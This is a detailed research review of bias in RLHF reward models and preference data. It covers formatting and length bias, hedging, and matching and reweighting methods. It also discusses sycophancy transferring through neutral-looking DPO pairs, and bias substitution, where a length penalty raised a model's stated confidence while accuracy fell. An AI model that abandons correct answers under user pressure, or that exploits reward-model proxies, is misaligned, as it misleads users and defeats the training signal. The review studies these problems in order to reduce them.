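More recent reward models still have the problem. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on RM-Bench. On average, the models picked the better answer 88% of the time when it had the more elaborate formatting, 74% when both answers had the same formatting, and 46% when the worse answer had the more elaborate formatting. Testing only on pairs with the same formatting would hide the bias almost completely, since the six models scored between 73% and 76% on those pairs but between 34% and 54% when the worse answer had the more elaborate formatting.

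To locate the bias inside the reward models, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove only the markup. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the models' internal activity on the two versions, then switched off the ten features that responded most consistently to markup. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hardest pairs and fell by 5.1 on the easiest, which narrowed the gap between them from 42 points to about 30. Some of the remaining gap may be due to length, because the length-only weights described earlier also had a large effect on these pairs.

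The features that Sun and colleagues found in one reward model also reduced the bias in five others built on the same family of base models. They infer that the bias comes from representations the models share, not from each model's own training. If so, matching would leave much of the bias in place, since matched pairs do not remove an existing preference. But models that represent Markdown in the same way may not prefer it equally. When Sun and colleagues transferred the features to the reward model from Tülu 3, its accuracy on the easiest pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, a much larger drop than in the other models. Training evidently affects how much a model relies on these features.

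### Hedging, politeness and model style

*One Bias After Another* measures how several less visible features of responses affect five reward models. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. Politeness had a smaller effect when Sun and colleagues added polite phrases to the rejected responses, lowering one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%.

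A program can count hedges and polite phrases, so matching could handle them like list items, although nobody seems to have tried. The five reward models gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. This style is harder to match because no short list of features describes it, and when the same two generators produce every pair, it always coincides with the label.

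The researchers also tested which biases they could reduce by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. This worked for length, hedging and the order of answers, but not for sycophancy or model style. Although this method differs from matching, the biases it failed to reduce are also the ones that would be hardest to quantify and match on.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

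Topic and content have received even less attention than formatting, and there seems to be no published test of matching on subject matter. The most relevant evidence comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026), in which a behaviour passed from one model to another through pairs that did not visibly contain it. The behaviour was abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers measured how often this happened by asking 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then challenging each answer with 11 prompts, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again."

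They trained the 7B Olmo 3 model on different parts of its preference data.

| Data used for DPO | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.5% |
| Full Olmo 3 data | 31.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 38.1% |
| The same Qwen models, labels reversed | 0.6% |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the fourth row.) Reversing the labels does not solve the problem, because it also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly by making more of its answers unreadable.

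The responses affect the rate more than the prompts do. DPO on Tülu 3's original data lowered the rate in that model from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses raised it at least as much as DPO did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO.

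The researchers could not find the cause in the pairs themselves. Only 4% of the data are multi-turn conversations, and only 11 of those contain a user correcting a fact. None of the 11 shows a model wrongly giving in. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response endorsed the user's position, without telling it which response was chosen. The average difference between chosen and rejected responses was −0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. When only one response endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

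Matching on agreement would have changed almost nothing, because the dataset was already balanced on it. Where the user was wrong, the preferred response was even more likely to disagree than the rejected one. The 100-token length filter did not prevent the problem, though it covered only Olmo 3's chat and multi-turn pairs. Nobody has balanced length and formatting across all the pairs and then measured sycophancy.

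There is a theoretical reason to expect little from such a test. Blank and colleagues point out that when one model C writes every chosen response and another model R writes every rejected one, the score that best explains the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

which measures how much more likely C is than R to write the response y. A model that learns this score will favour whatever C does more often than R, perhaps even on prompts unlike those in the dataset.

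Filtering with a caliper does not change that score. Whether a pair survives depends on how similar the two texts are and not on which model wrote which, so if the models wrote their responses independently, the odds that C wrote a given response are the same before and after filtering. The filter removes evidence about length, but every other sign of which model wrote a response still predicts the label. Across-pair balancing drops pairs according to which response won, so it does change the odds, but only for the features it balances.

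Searching for the harmful pairs also failed. Blank and colleagues scored each pair with an attribution method, which compares the difference in the model's internal activity between the two responses with the change that DPO caused in the model. Dropping the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Blank and colleagues also selected the 25,000 pairs whose labels best fitted an instruction to yield to social pressure. Training on these raised sycophancy by less than three points more than training on 25,000 random pairs.

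The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. With random samples of the Qwen pairs, the rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. A matching procedure that discarded half the pairs for unrelated reasons would probably leave most of the effect.

Blank and colleagues suggest taking chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. This is a form of matching on the generators instead of the text. They support it with a correlation. Across their pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. But the six pairs that include Qwen3-0.6B, whose own rate is only 0.6%, account for most of this. Without them, the published rates give a figure of about 18% for the remaining ten pairs. Some of those ten count directly against the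 suggestion:

| Chosen over rejected | Generators' own rates | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B over Qwen3-4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B over Llama-3.2-1B | 26.3% and 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |

The generators in the first three rows have similar sycophancy rates, yet the trained model's rate moved well away from its initial 12.5%. The last two rows fit the hypothesis better, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and preferring its responses made the trained model more sycophantic.

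Part of what transferred may be obedience. Several of the challenges are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", and a more capable model may be more likely to follow them. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, compared with 96.7% afterwards. The size rule is supposed to teach instruction following, so this bias would be difficult to separate from the target quality by any kind of matching.

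### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model with a later version that its developers had fine-tuned on data designed to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. The model's preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. This could simply mean that the new data favoured lists.

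Lamparth and colleagues describe a more general mechanism, which they call reward bias substitution. When a language model trains against a reward model, its responses shift towards higher scores, and features that tend to occur together shift together. In their simplest model, where the features follow a bell curve, the average of feature j changes by

(1/β) · Σ_k C_jk · w_k.

Here w_k is the reward model's weight on feature k, C_jk is the covariance of features j and k in the starting model's responses, and β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point.

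Suppose the features are length, confidence and true quality, each with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and β is also 1. Longer answers contain more hedges, so let length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, with confidence and quality uncorrelated. Training then raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the reward for length lowers it by 0.5. If we remove the reward for length, confidence rises by 1, twice as much as before, even though its weight is the same.

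Length bias may limit sycophancy in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward model that scores long answers higher would indirectly discourage taking the person's side, and length balancing would remove that effect.

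Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by comparing language models trained with and without it:

- **Success:** true quality rises and no other unwanted feature shifts.
- **Contaminated success:** true quality rises, but another unwanted feature shifts too.
- **Substitution:** another unwanted feature shifts and true quality does not rise.
- **Overcorrection:** true quality falls, although no other unwanted feature shifts.
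- **No effect:** neither changes.

They produced substitution by penalizing length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty increased from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also predicted less well whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate of sycophancy did not measurably change.

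Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both to change. The rise in confidence is too small to explain a 15-point loss of accuracy by itself. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer. The classification applies whether or not the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy, but the cause matters for fixing the problem.

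This was a reward penalty rather than matching, so the numbers do not carry over. A penalty pushes answers to become shorter, whereas within-pair matching only stops the data from adding a preference for length. The mechanism still applies, because it works the same way whatever reduces the weight on length. Matching may also increase the weight on some unmatched features, because it retrains the reward model on pairs in which length cannot help predict the labels. The penalty does not carry this risk because it leaves the reward model unchanged.

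Length balancing can shorten answers more than this penalty did. In the WebGPT replication, answers became 37% shorter, compared with 17% here. The replication didn't include a measure of confidence.

### Why tests on fixed responses cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit dataset, a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a dataset can reliably distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response.

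The proof keeps the audit dataset, the reward model and the correction the same and varies only the language model that will train against the reward. Every audit score is therefore identical, but the outcomes can still differ because they depend on how features correlate in each language model's own responses. The table continues the example above and shows what happens to four starting models when we remove the reward for length.

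| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

Audit scores can still be useful, but the theorem shows that they cannot be conclusive when the audit responses come from somewhere other than the model being trained. Auditing that model's own responses would reveal the correlations in the table, though ranking accuracy would still not detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking the same but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the language model moves further from its starting point.

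The balance checks described earlier use less information than these audits, only the features and labels of the training pairs. A dataset can pass every balance check and still produce any of the four outcomes.

Lamparth and colleagues also found this kind of failure in a published method that adjusts rewards for length after training. When they pooled the responses to all prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, the four most advanced models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. The pooled figure was misleading because training and selection compare answers to the same prompt.

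A second theorem shows that researchers can identify the outcome by comparing the language models trained with and without the correction, provided they measure true quality and every unwanted feature in the new responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short reinforcement learning run or best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They advise using at least two starting models from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can rule out substitution only among the features it tracks, so, like matching, it depends on which features researchers list.

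The 30 published corrections in their survey all fell short of this. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported an improvement in trained or selected responses but did not track a stated set of other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality on such responses. The two length-balancing experiments are among the five in which quality fell. Lamparth and colleagues consider the results of these two experiments consistent with overcorrection, but cannot rule out substitution because neither experiment measured any other unwanted feature. If anyone has kept the answers from those experiments, scoring them for confidence and sycophancy would be an easy first step.

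## What matching costs

Matching discards pairs, changes which kinds of pair remain, and can remove part of what a reward model should learn from the data. A model trained on matched data may do worse for any of these reasons, and researchers cannot tell which from an accuracy score alone. The loss of pairs is the easiest of these effects to predict.

### Lost pairs

Suppose the longer response wins a share p of N pairs, where p is above one half and few pairs have equal lengths. Across-pair balancing needs as many longer winners as shorter winners. There are only (1 − p)N shorter winners, so even if we keep all of them, we can keep only the same number of longer winners. The retention rate is therefore at most

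2(1 − p).

The table applies this bound to the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced and to two of the fixed generator pairs that Curci and colleagues tested. The last column is for weighting instead of subsampling.

| Dataset | Longer response wins | Most that subsampling can keep | Effective size with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 89% | 99% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 81% | 96% |
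| RLCD | 63.1% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 37% | 60% |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 26% | 45% |

Balancing within bins usually loses more than this, because each bin can keep only twice as many pairs as it has on its smaller side. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time in one bin and 40% in another of the same size. It wins 60% overall, so the bound is 80% of the pairs. But the first bin keeps 40% of its pairs and the second keeps 80%, so only 60% remain overall. Binning reaches the bound only if no bin has a surplus of shorter winners. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the bound was 64. Matching on length alone reached it, but matching on lists as well reduced the total to 60, because one stratum had two more shorter winners than longer ones.

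Chance also produces surpluses, and balancing them discards a larger share of the pairs in small bins. If each side is equally likely to win, the two sides' win counts in a bin of 100 pairs differ by about 8 on average, so balancing discards 8% of the pairs. In a bin of four pairs it discards 1.5 on average, or 38%, and a pair alone in its bin is always discarded.

Matching discards more pairs as the number of features grows, because each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Five features with ten bins each make 10⁵ = 100,000 cells, while RLCD has only 40,000 pairs. The next table gives the expected retention rate when 40,000 pairs fall into the cells at random and the features are unrelated to the label. There is no confound to remove in this case, so all of the discarded pairs are lost unnecessarily.

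| Features | Cells | Pairs per cell | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4,000 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 96% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 40 | 87% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 2% |

Correlations between features would reduce this loss, and a real confound would add to it.

Wider bins keep more data but leave larger differences inside each bin. Wan simulated this tradeoff with 5,000 subjects and seven variables. The default rule created 14 bins per variable, or about 105 million cells, which left few matches, and the estimates varied widely. Using three bins per variable created only 2,187 cells and stabilized the estimates, but they were accurate only when a correctly specified regression removed the remaining imbalance.

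### Weighting, or generating more

Weighting keeps every pair. With the overlap weights described earlier, each longer winner counts 1 − p and each shorter winner counts p, and the effective sample size works out at

4p(1 − p)

times the original number of pairs. That is always 2p times the bound for subsampling, so the advantage of weighting grows with the imbalance. It assumes that the weights keep their influence throughout training, which is doubtful for long runs of large networks.

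Effective sample size also doesn't measure how varied the examples are. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives an extreme case from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled as contradictions and in only 13 with another label. Giving the 13 the same total weight as the 2,368 would leave an effective sample of about 52, but a model would still have only those 13 examples from which to learn how "nobody" is used without a contradiction. Serrano and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety is one reason models trained on their reweighted data remained biased.

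Makers of synthetic data can also generate new pairs to replace those they discard. To end up with 40,000 balanced pairs, they would need about 54,000 with RLCD's imbalance, or about 154,000 with that of the Gemma pair. When the label comes from the size rule or a contrasting prompt, the extra pairs require only the computing time to write them. When a judge supplies the labels, a caliper can remove pairs before they are judged, because it needs no labels. Across-pair balancing has to know which response won, so it discards pairs that the judge has already labeled.

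Human judgments are much harder to replace than synthetic pairs. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,000 assessments of legal documents from practising lawyers, whose time it valued at $48,500. For most synthetic datasets, I expect lost pairs to be the least serious drawback of matching. But generating more pairs helps only if the generators sometimes produce the rare kind needed for balance. If the chosen response is always the longer one, a larger sample will still contain no pairs in which it is shorter.

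### A different mix of pairs

Matching can change the mix of prompts, and more data does not correct this because the new pairs pass through the same filter. A caliper keeps more pairs from prompts on which the two generators write alike. Suppose half the prompts ask for a fact and half are open-ended, and 80% of the factual pairs but only 20% of the open-ended ones fall within the caliper. Factual prompts then make up 80% of the matched data, and the reward model learns much less about open-ended questions. Giving the two types equal total weight would restore the original mix, but the effective sample size would fall from 50% of the original data to 32%.

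Medical studies have the same problem when some treated patients can't be matched. Wan simulated a treatment that helped some patients more than others. When about 30% of patients received it, matching dropped some of the treated patients, and a simple comparison of the matched groups no longer gave the average effect for everyone treated. Wan corrected this by estimating how the effect depended on patients' characteristics, then averaging the estimated effects over all treated patients, including the unmatched ones.

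Matched pairs may also have smaller quality gaps. If the longer response wins 82% of the time and the length differences (preferred minus rejected) follow a bell curve, their average is about 0.9 standard deviations. Suppose the quality gap averages one standard deviation and has a correlation of 0.5 with the length difference. The expected quality gap among pairs of equal length is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. These figures are invented, but a smaller gap matters for data built by the size rule, which relies on the gap between the generators. It makes it more likely that the larger model's response is not the better one.

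Across-pair balancing can concentrate labelling errors. Suppose the longer response is better in 90% of pairs, and a judge mislabels 10% of pairs at random. The shorter response then wins 18% of the time, and half of those wins are errors. Subsampling until shorter winners make up half the dataset raises the overall error rate from 10% to about 26%.

Removing one confound can introduce another, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) found while building the benchmark for model judges described in *JudgeSense*. Annotators had preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons in their human vote data. Balancing length, they report, "installed a difficulty confound in place of the verbosity one". Comparing lengths would not have revealed the new confound, and they note that each defect in their benchmark survived every check not designed to find it. Comparing judge agreement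 or score gaps before and after matching would be a sensible precaution for preference data too.

### How much balancing is too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that both too little and too much balancing fail. Their example of too little is a dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it would then label "not very good" as positive. Removing that shortcut requires balancing combinations of words as well.

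Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate too much balancing with the XOR function, which returns 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Neither input predicts the output alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the combinations adds each of the four cases again with the opposite output, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens with text if one balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document. They leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps enough signal.

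They also doubt that finding such a point would be desirable. Some correlations are useful defaults. For example, a reader without further context should assume that people are happy to receive a gift, even though this is sometimes wrong. Length could be a similar default for a reward model that cannot tell which of two answers is more complete.

One reply is that matching can be worthwhile without removing every correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge in a footnote that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization. Another is that the XOR example applies only if the balanced combinations include the target quality. After balancing length, lists and domain together, a correct answer can still be distinguished from an incorrect one of the same length and format. This second reply seems right, provided the surface features are not proxies for quality.

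The experiment by Serrano and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They reweighted four datasets to make thousands of individual words less predictive of the label, and succeeded in three. Retrained models showed weaker signs of relying on those words, and their validation accuracy stayed within about a point of the original. But the evidence of bias remained very strong in two of the three datasets. The reweighting also made two-word phrases more predictive, and their average imbalance in SNLI rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Matching a preference dataset on a handful of features is much easier than reweighting for 3,866 words, but it could also make the features left out of the matching more predictive.

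Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, focus on causes rather than the number of features. They show that balancing a dataset often does not amount to removing only the unwanted dependency, and that it can interfere with other remedies such as regularization. They recommend drawing the causal graph first. For preference data, that means deciding whether length is a by-product of the generator or part of what makes an answer better.

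### Length and content in legal writing

That decision is hard even with expert readers, as the *JudgmentBench* data show. For 30 legal tasks, a language model wrote documents at three quality levels, following prompts that asked for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. Lawyers then compared documents from different levels. The document from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, yet the lawyers preferred it only 66.9% of the time.

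If the labels came from the intended quality level, as in contrast-built data, balancing length could keep at most 1.4% of the 1,530 comparisons, or about 21. With the lawyers' choices as labels, it could keep about two thirds. The documents are the same in both cases, so the number of comparisons lost to matching depends heavily on where the labels come from.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by about as many words as it had been shorter before. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 new comparisons. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

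To interpret this, the researchers split the preference into a part L that changes sign with the length difference and a part Q that does not:

before = 50% + Q + L, after = 50% + Q − L.

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were equally long. The estimate is imprecise, because the confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

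If the lawyers' response to length is pure bias, matching on length would remove only an error, but if it reflects useful analysis, matching would discard about two thirds of what they were responding to. The experiment cannot tell which is true, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that has to write 800 more words may well add relevant points. Padding the weaker document with text that adds nothing would be a cleaner test of bias.

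The size of the length difference mattered little in the original comparisons. Lawyers preferred the better document 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences, up to 337 words, and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Loose calipers may therefore fail to remove the length confound, since readers may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is.

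### Controls of equal size

Comparing a matched dataset with the original mixes the effect of balance with the effect of having less data, so the accuracy losses in the two main length-balancing experiments could come from either or both. A fairer test adds a random subset of the original data with as many pairs as the matched set. The gap between the full data and the random subset measures the effect of having less data, and the gap between the random subset and the matched set measures the effect of everything else that matching changed. A second random subset, drawn to have the matched set's mix of prompts, would also separate out part of the effect of the change in population.

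*LitBench* shows how hard a comparison is to interpret without this control, even when the smaller dataset produces the better model. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built its preference pairs from Reddit stories, using upvotes as labels. The chosen story was longer in 65.25% of pairs, so they sorted the length differences into 100 bins and pruned pairs until the two sides were symmetric. A reward model trained on the remaining 43,827 pairs did better than one trained on 1.03 million pairs without length balancing, which levelled off at 70% accuracy and usually favoured the longer story. But the larger dataset had also skipped other quality filters, and the test set was also balanced by length, which disadvantages a model that favours longer stories.

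A random subset can also expose side effects of selection. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines methods that keep the training examples with the greatest estimated influence on a model. The shorter response was chosen in 40.3% of the full pool and 39.9% of a random tenth, but in 80.6% of the tenth selected by one such method, TracIn. Random sampling barely changed the length balance, so TracIn's selection must have caused the shift. Anyone who balances a dataset and then filters it for quality should check the balance again.

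The clearest use of an equal-size control comes from medical imaging. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. Combining data from two hospitals with different disease rates makes the hospital a confound, and networks can easily detect which hospital an X-ray came from. One network could tell two groups of hospitals apart with 99.6% accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers measured accuracy separately for healthy and diseased patients at each of the two hospitals and reported the lowest of the four figures.

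Adding a second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 cases. Balancing the disease rates by undersampling helped in 45 of those 47, although only 33 of them then did better than training on one hospital. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the extra data had already helped.

Much of that harm seems to come from the lost data. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, performance fell in 16% of tasks, compared with 27% when they did not. The exact shares may not carry over to preference data, but researchers who balance lengths without this control could easily mistake the effect of a smaller dataset for an effect of balancing.

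Compton and colleagues offer another explanation for the remaining failures. Balancing makes hospital and disease independent across the dataset, but the two can still be related among similar-looking images if an image does not fully reveal its hospital. Token count can always be computed from a response, so this problem should not affect matching on length. It could affect matching on features that the text only partly reveals, such as which model wrote it.

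## Other ways to change the data

Matching improves balance by discarding pairs. Apart from using more generators, the main alternatives are to add pairs or to change how much each pair counts in training. The responses in an added pair usually either differ in quality but share a surface feature, like the pairs that within-pair matching keeps, or have equal quality but differ in their surface features. In the linear model, pairs of equal length leave an existing length preference unchanged, while pairs of equal quality reduce it.

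### Rewriting responses to separate length from content

Counterfactual augmentation rewrites a response to change one feature, such as its length, while keeping everything else the same. The rewrite stands in for the response the generator would have written if only that feature had been different.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, did this for length. They took 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response was the preferred one, then followed four steps:

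1. Sort response lengths into five bins, from very short to very long.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses in two ways. One changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler. The other changes the content, for example by removing details, but stays in the same length bin.
3. Ask a reward model which original response it prefers, then ask again after a rewrite has given one response the other's length. If more than half of these rewrites reverse the ranking, treat the original preference as length bias.
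4. For the biased pairs, train on the reversed rankings. Add pairs in which an original response beats a version of itself with similar length and worse content.

The pairs added in step 4 are coarsened within-pair matches that the researchers created rather than searched for. The five bins are very wide, so responses in the same bin can still differ noticeably in length.

The rewriting produced about 945,000 pairs. The reward model's preference counted as length bias in 47% of the original pairs. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

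Kim and colleagues tested a 3B reward model on human votes in which the preferred answer was clearly shorter. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, and its average accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing gives 50% on both tests. On these figures, the model stopped favouring long answers but still could not tell good answers from bad ones.

The language model trained against this reward model nevertheless had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19.0% for a model trained against the original reward model. Its answers were also 45% shorter. Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rate, because a competing method called ODIN, which gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, produced equally short answers but a win rate of only 12.2%. Still, it is surprising that a reward model with near-chance accuracy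 could nearly double the win rate, so this result needs a replication with a stronger reward model.

### When a rewrite changes more than intended

The method assumes that a rewriter can change length without changing content. Suppose answer A lists four side effects of a drug in 200 words and answer B lists three in 120 words. If GPT-4o-mini cuts A to 120 words and drops two side effects, B is now the better answer. Step 3 would count the reversal as length bias, and step 4 would train the reward model on it.

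Kim and colleagues used a small classifier to check that each rewrite had kept or changed the meaning as intended. It passed about 99% of the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini may be that reliable at rewriting, or the classifier may be too lenient to detect a missing detail.

Rewriting also leaves traces of the rewriter's style. In the pairs with similar length and different content, which make up about half of the final dataset, the original is always preferred to the GPT-4o-mini rewrite. A reward model could therefore learn to penalize GPT-4o-mini's phrasing regardless of content. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem in their test pairs by comparing two rewritten versions, and the same precaution would make sense for training data.

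### Borrowing responses from other prompts

An older method needs no rewriting and no list of confounds. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* (short for robust reward model), reused the responses already in a dataset of 700,000 pairs. For each prompt, they picked two other prompts at random and borrowed their four responses. They then labelled new pairs by two rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats a borrowed one.
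- Two borrowed responses tie.

Each original pair yields eight new pairs with a winner (two original responses against four borrowed ones) and six ties. Every response in the dataset wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. Therefore, across the new pairs with a winner, any feature that does not depend on the prompt is exactly as common among winners as among losers, including features nobody has thought of. This is across-pair balancing by addition. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs and half of the new ones, it wins about 51% of all pairs with a winner.

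Most of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from, since it can usually distinguish a recipe from a proof. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the original data, these made 2.4 million pairs.

The filter also changes the balance of response lengths. If the first reward model favours longer responses, it will make more mistakes on pairs in which a short relevant answer beats a long irrelevant one, and the filter will keep more of those pairs. This could explain why the chosen responses in the final dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

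The new data raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. A language model trained with DPO on the new reward model's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4, compared with 33.5% with the ordinary reward model's labels. Its answers were also 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate by less than a point, so most of the benefit came from the pairs with a winner.

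Liu and colleagues also planted a confound by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses. When each reward model picked the best of several answers, the one trained on the augmented data picked answers with this opening less often.

The main weakness is that the dataset is balanced as a whole but not within each domain. A relevant answer to a maths problem often has a box around the result, while an answer borrowed from a travel prompt does not. A box therefore predicts the winner in the new maths pairs, even though boxes are balanced overall. A reward model could also learn to check relevance first and then prefer the longer of two relevant answers, because longer answers still tend to win in the original pairs. Borrowing responses only from prompts in the same domain might help with the boxes, but nobody seems to have tried it.

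### Naming the quality instead of the confound

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that combines rewriting with borrowed prompts. A large language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality or relevance. It then improves a weaker answer or worsens a better one on a single attribute, and the direction of the change determines the label. The method does not require a list of surface features.

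Better answers are often longer, so these rewrites can introduce a length confound. To offset it, Crome also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is useful there, so the reward model should learn not to reward length alone. As with RRM, the model might learn this only for irrelevant answers and still favour longer answers among relevant ones.

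The rewriter's style is less of a problem than in the length experiment, because the rewritten version wins when the rewriter improves an answer and loses when it worsens one. If both kinds of rewrite are equally common, the traces of its style roughly cancel.

Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome and their own version of RRM on the same dataset, UltraFeedback. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

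| Type of reward model | Original data | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both responses together | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Scores each response separately | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Much of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety questions, where accuracy in the first row rose from 74.7% to 87.1%. In the second row, RRM did better than Crome on difficult chat questions, 69.2% to 65.8%.

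The researchers also tried several kinds of tie, and every version with ties did better than one that used only the rewrites. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. Ties in which the losing answer was rewritten to match the winner's content gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model's rankings survive changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases. Plain paraphrases are a riskier source of ties because they may accidentally change the quality of the answer.

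Crome requires a correct description of quality instead of a named confound. If the language model lists thoroughness as an attribute and treats padding as part of it, Crome will teach the reward model to value padding.

### Tie training

RRM and Crome use ties to supplement their main corrections, whereas tie training relies on ties entirely. Moya and colleagues, who prove that spurious weight comes from mean bias and leakage, propose adding pairs of responses with equal quality but different surface features, and randomly labeling one response in each pair "chosen". They keep all the original pairs and don't change the training loss.

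When each response is equally likely to win, the expected loss on a tie is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

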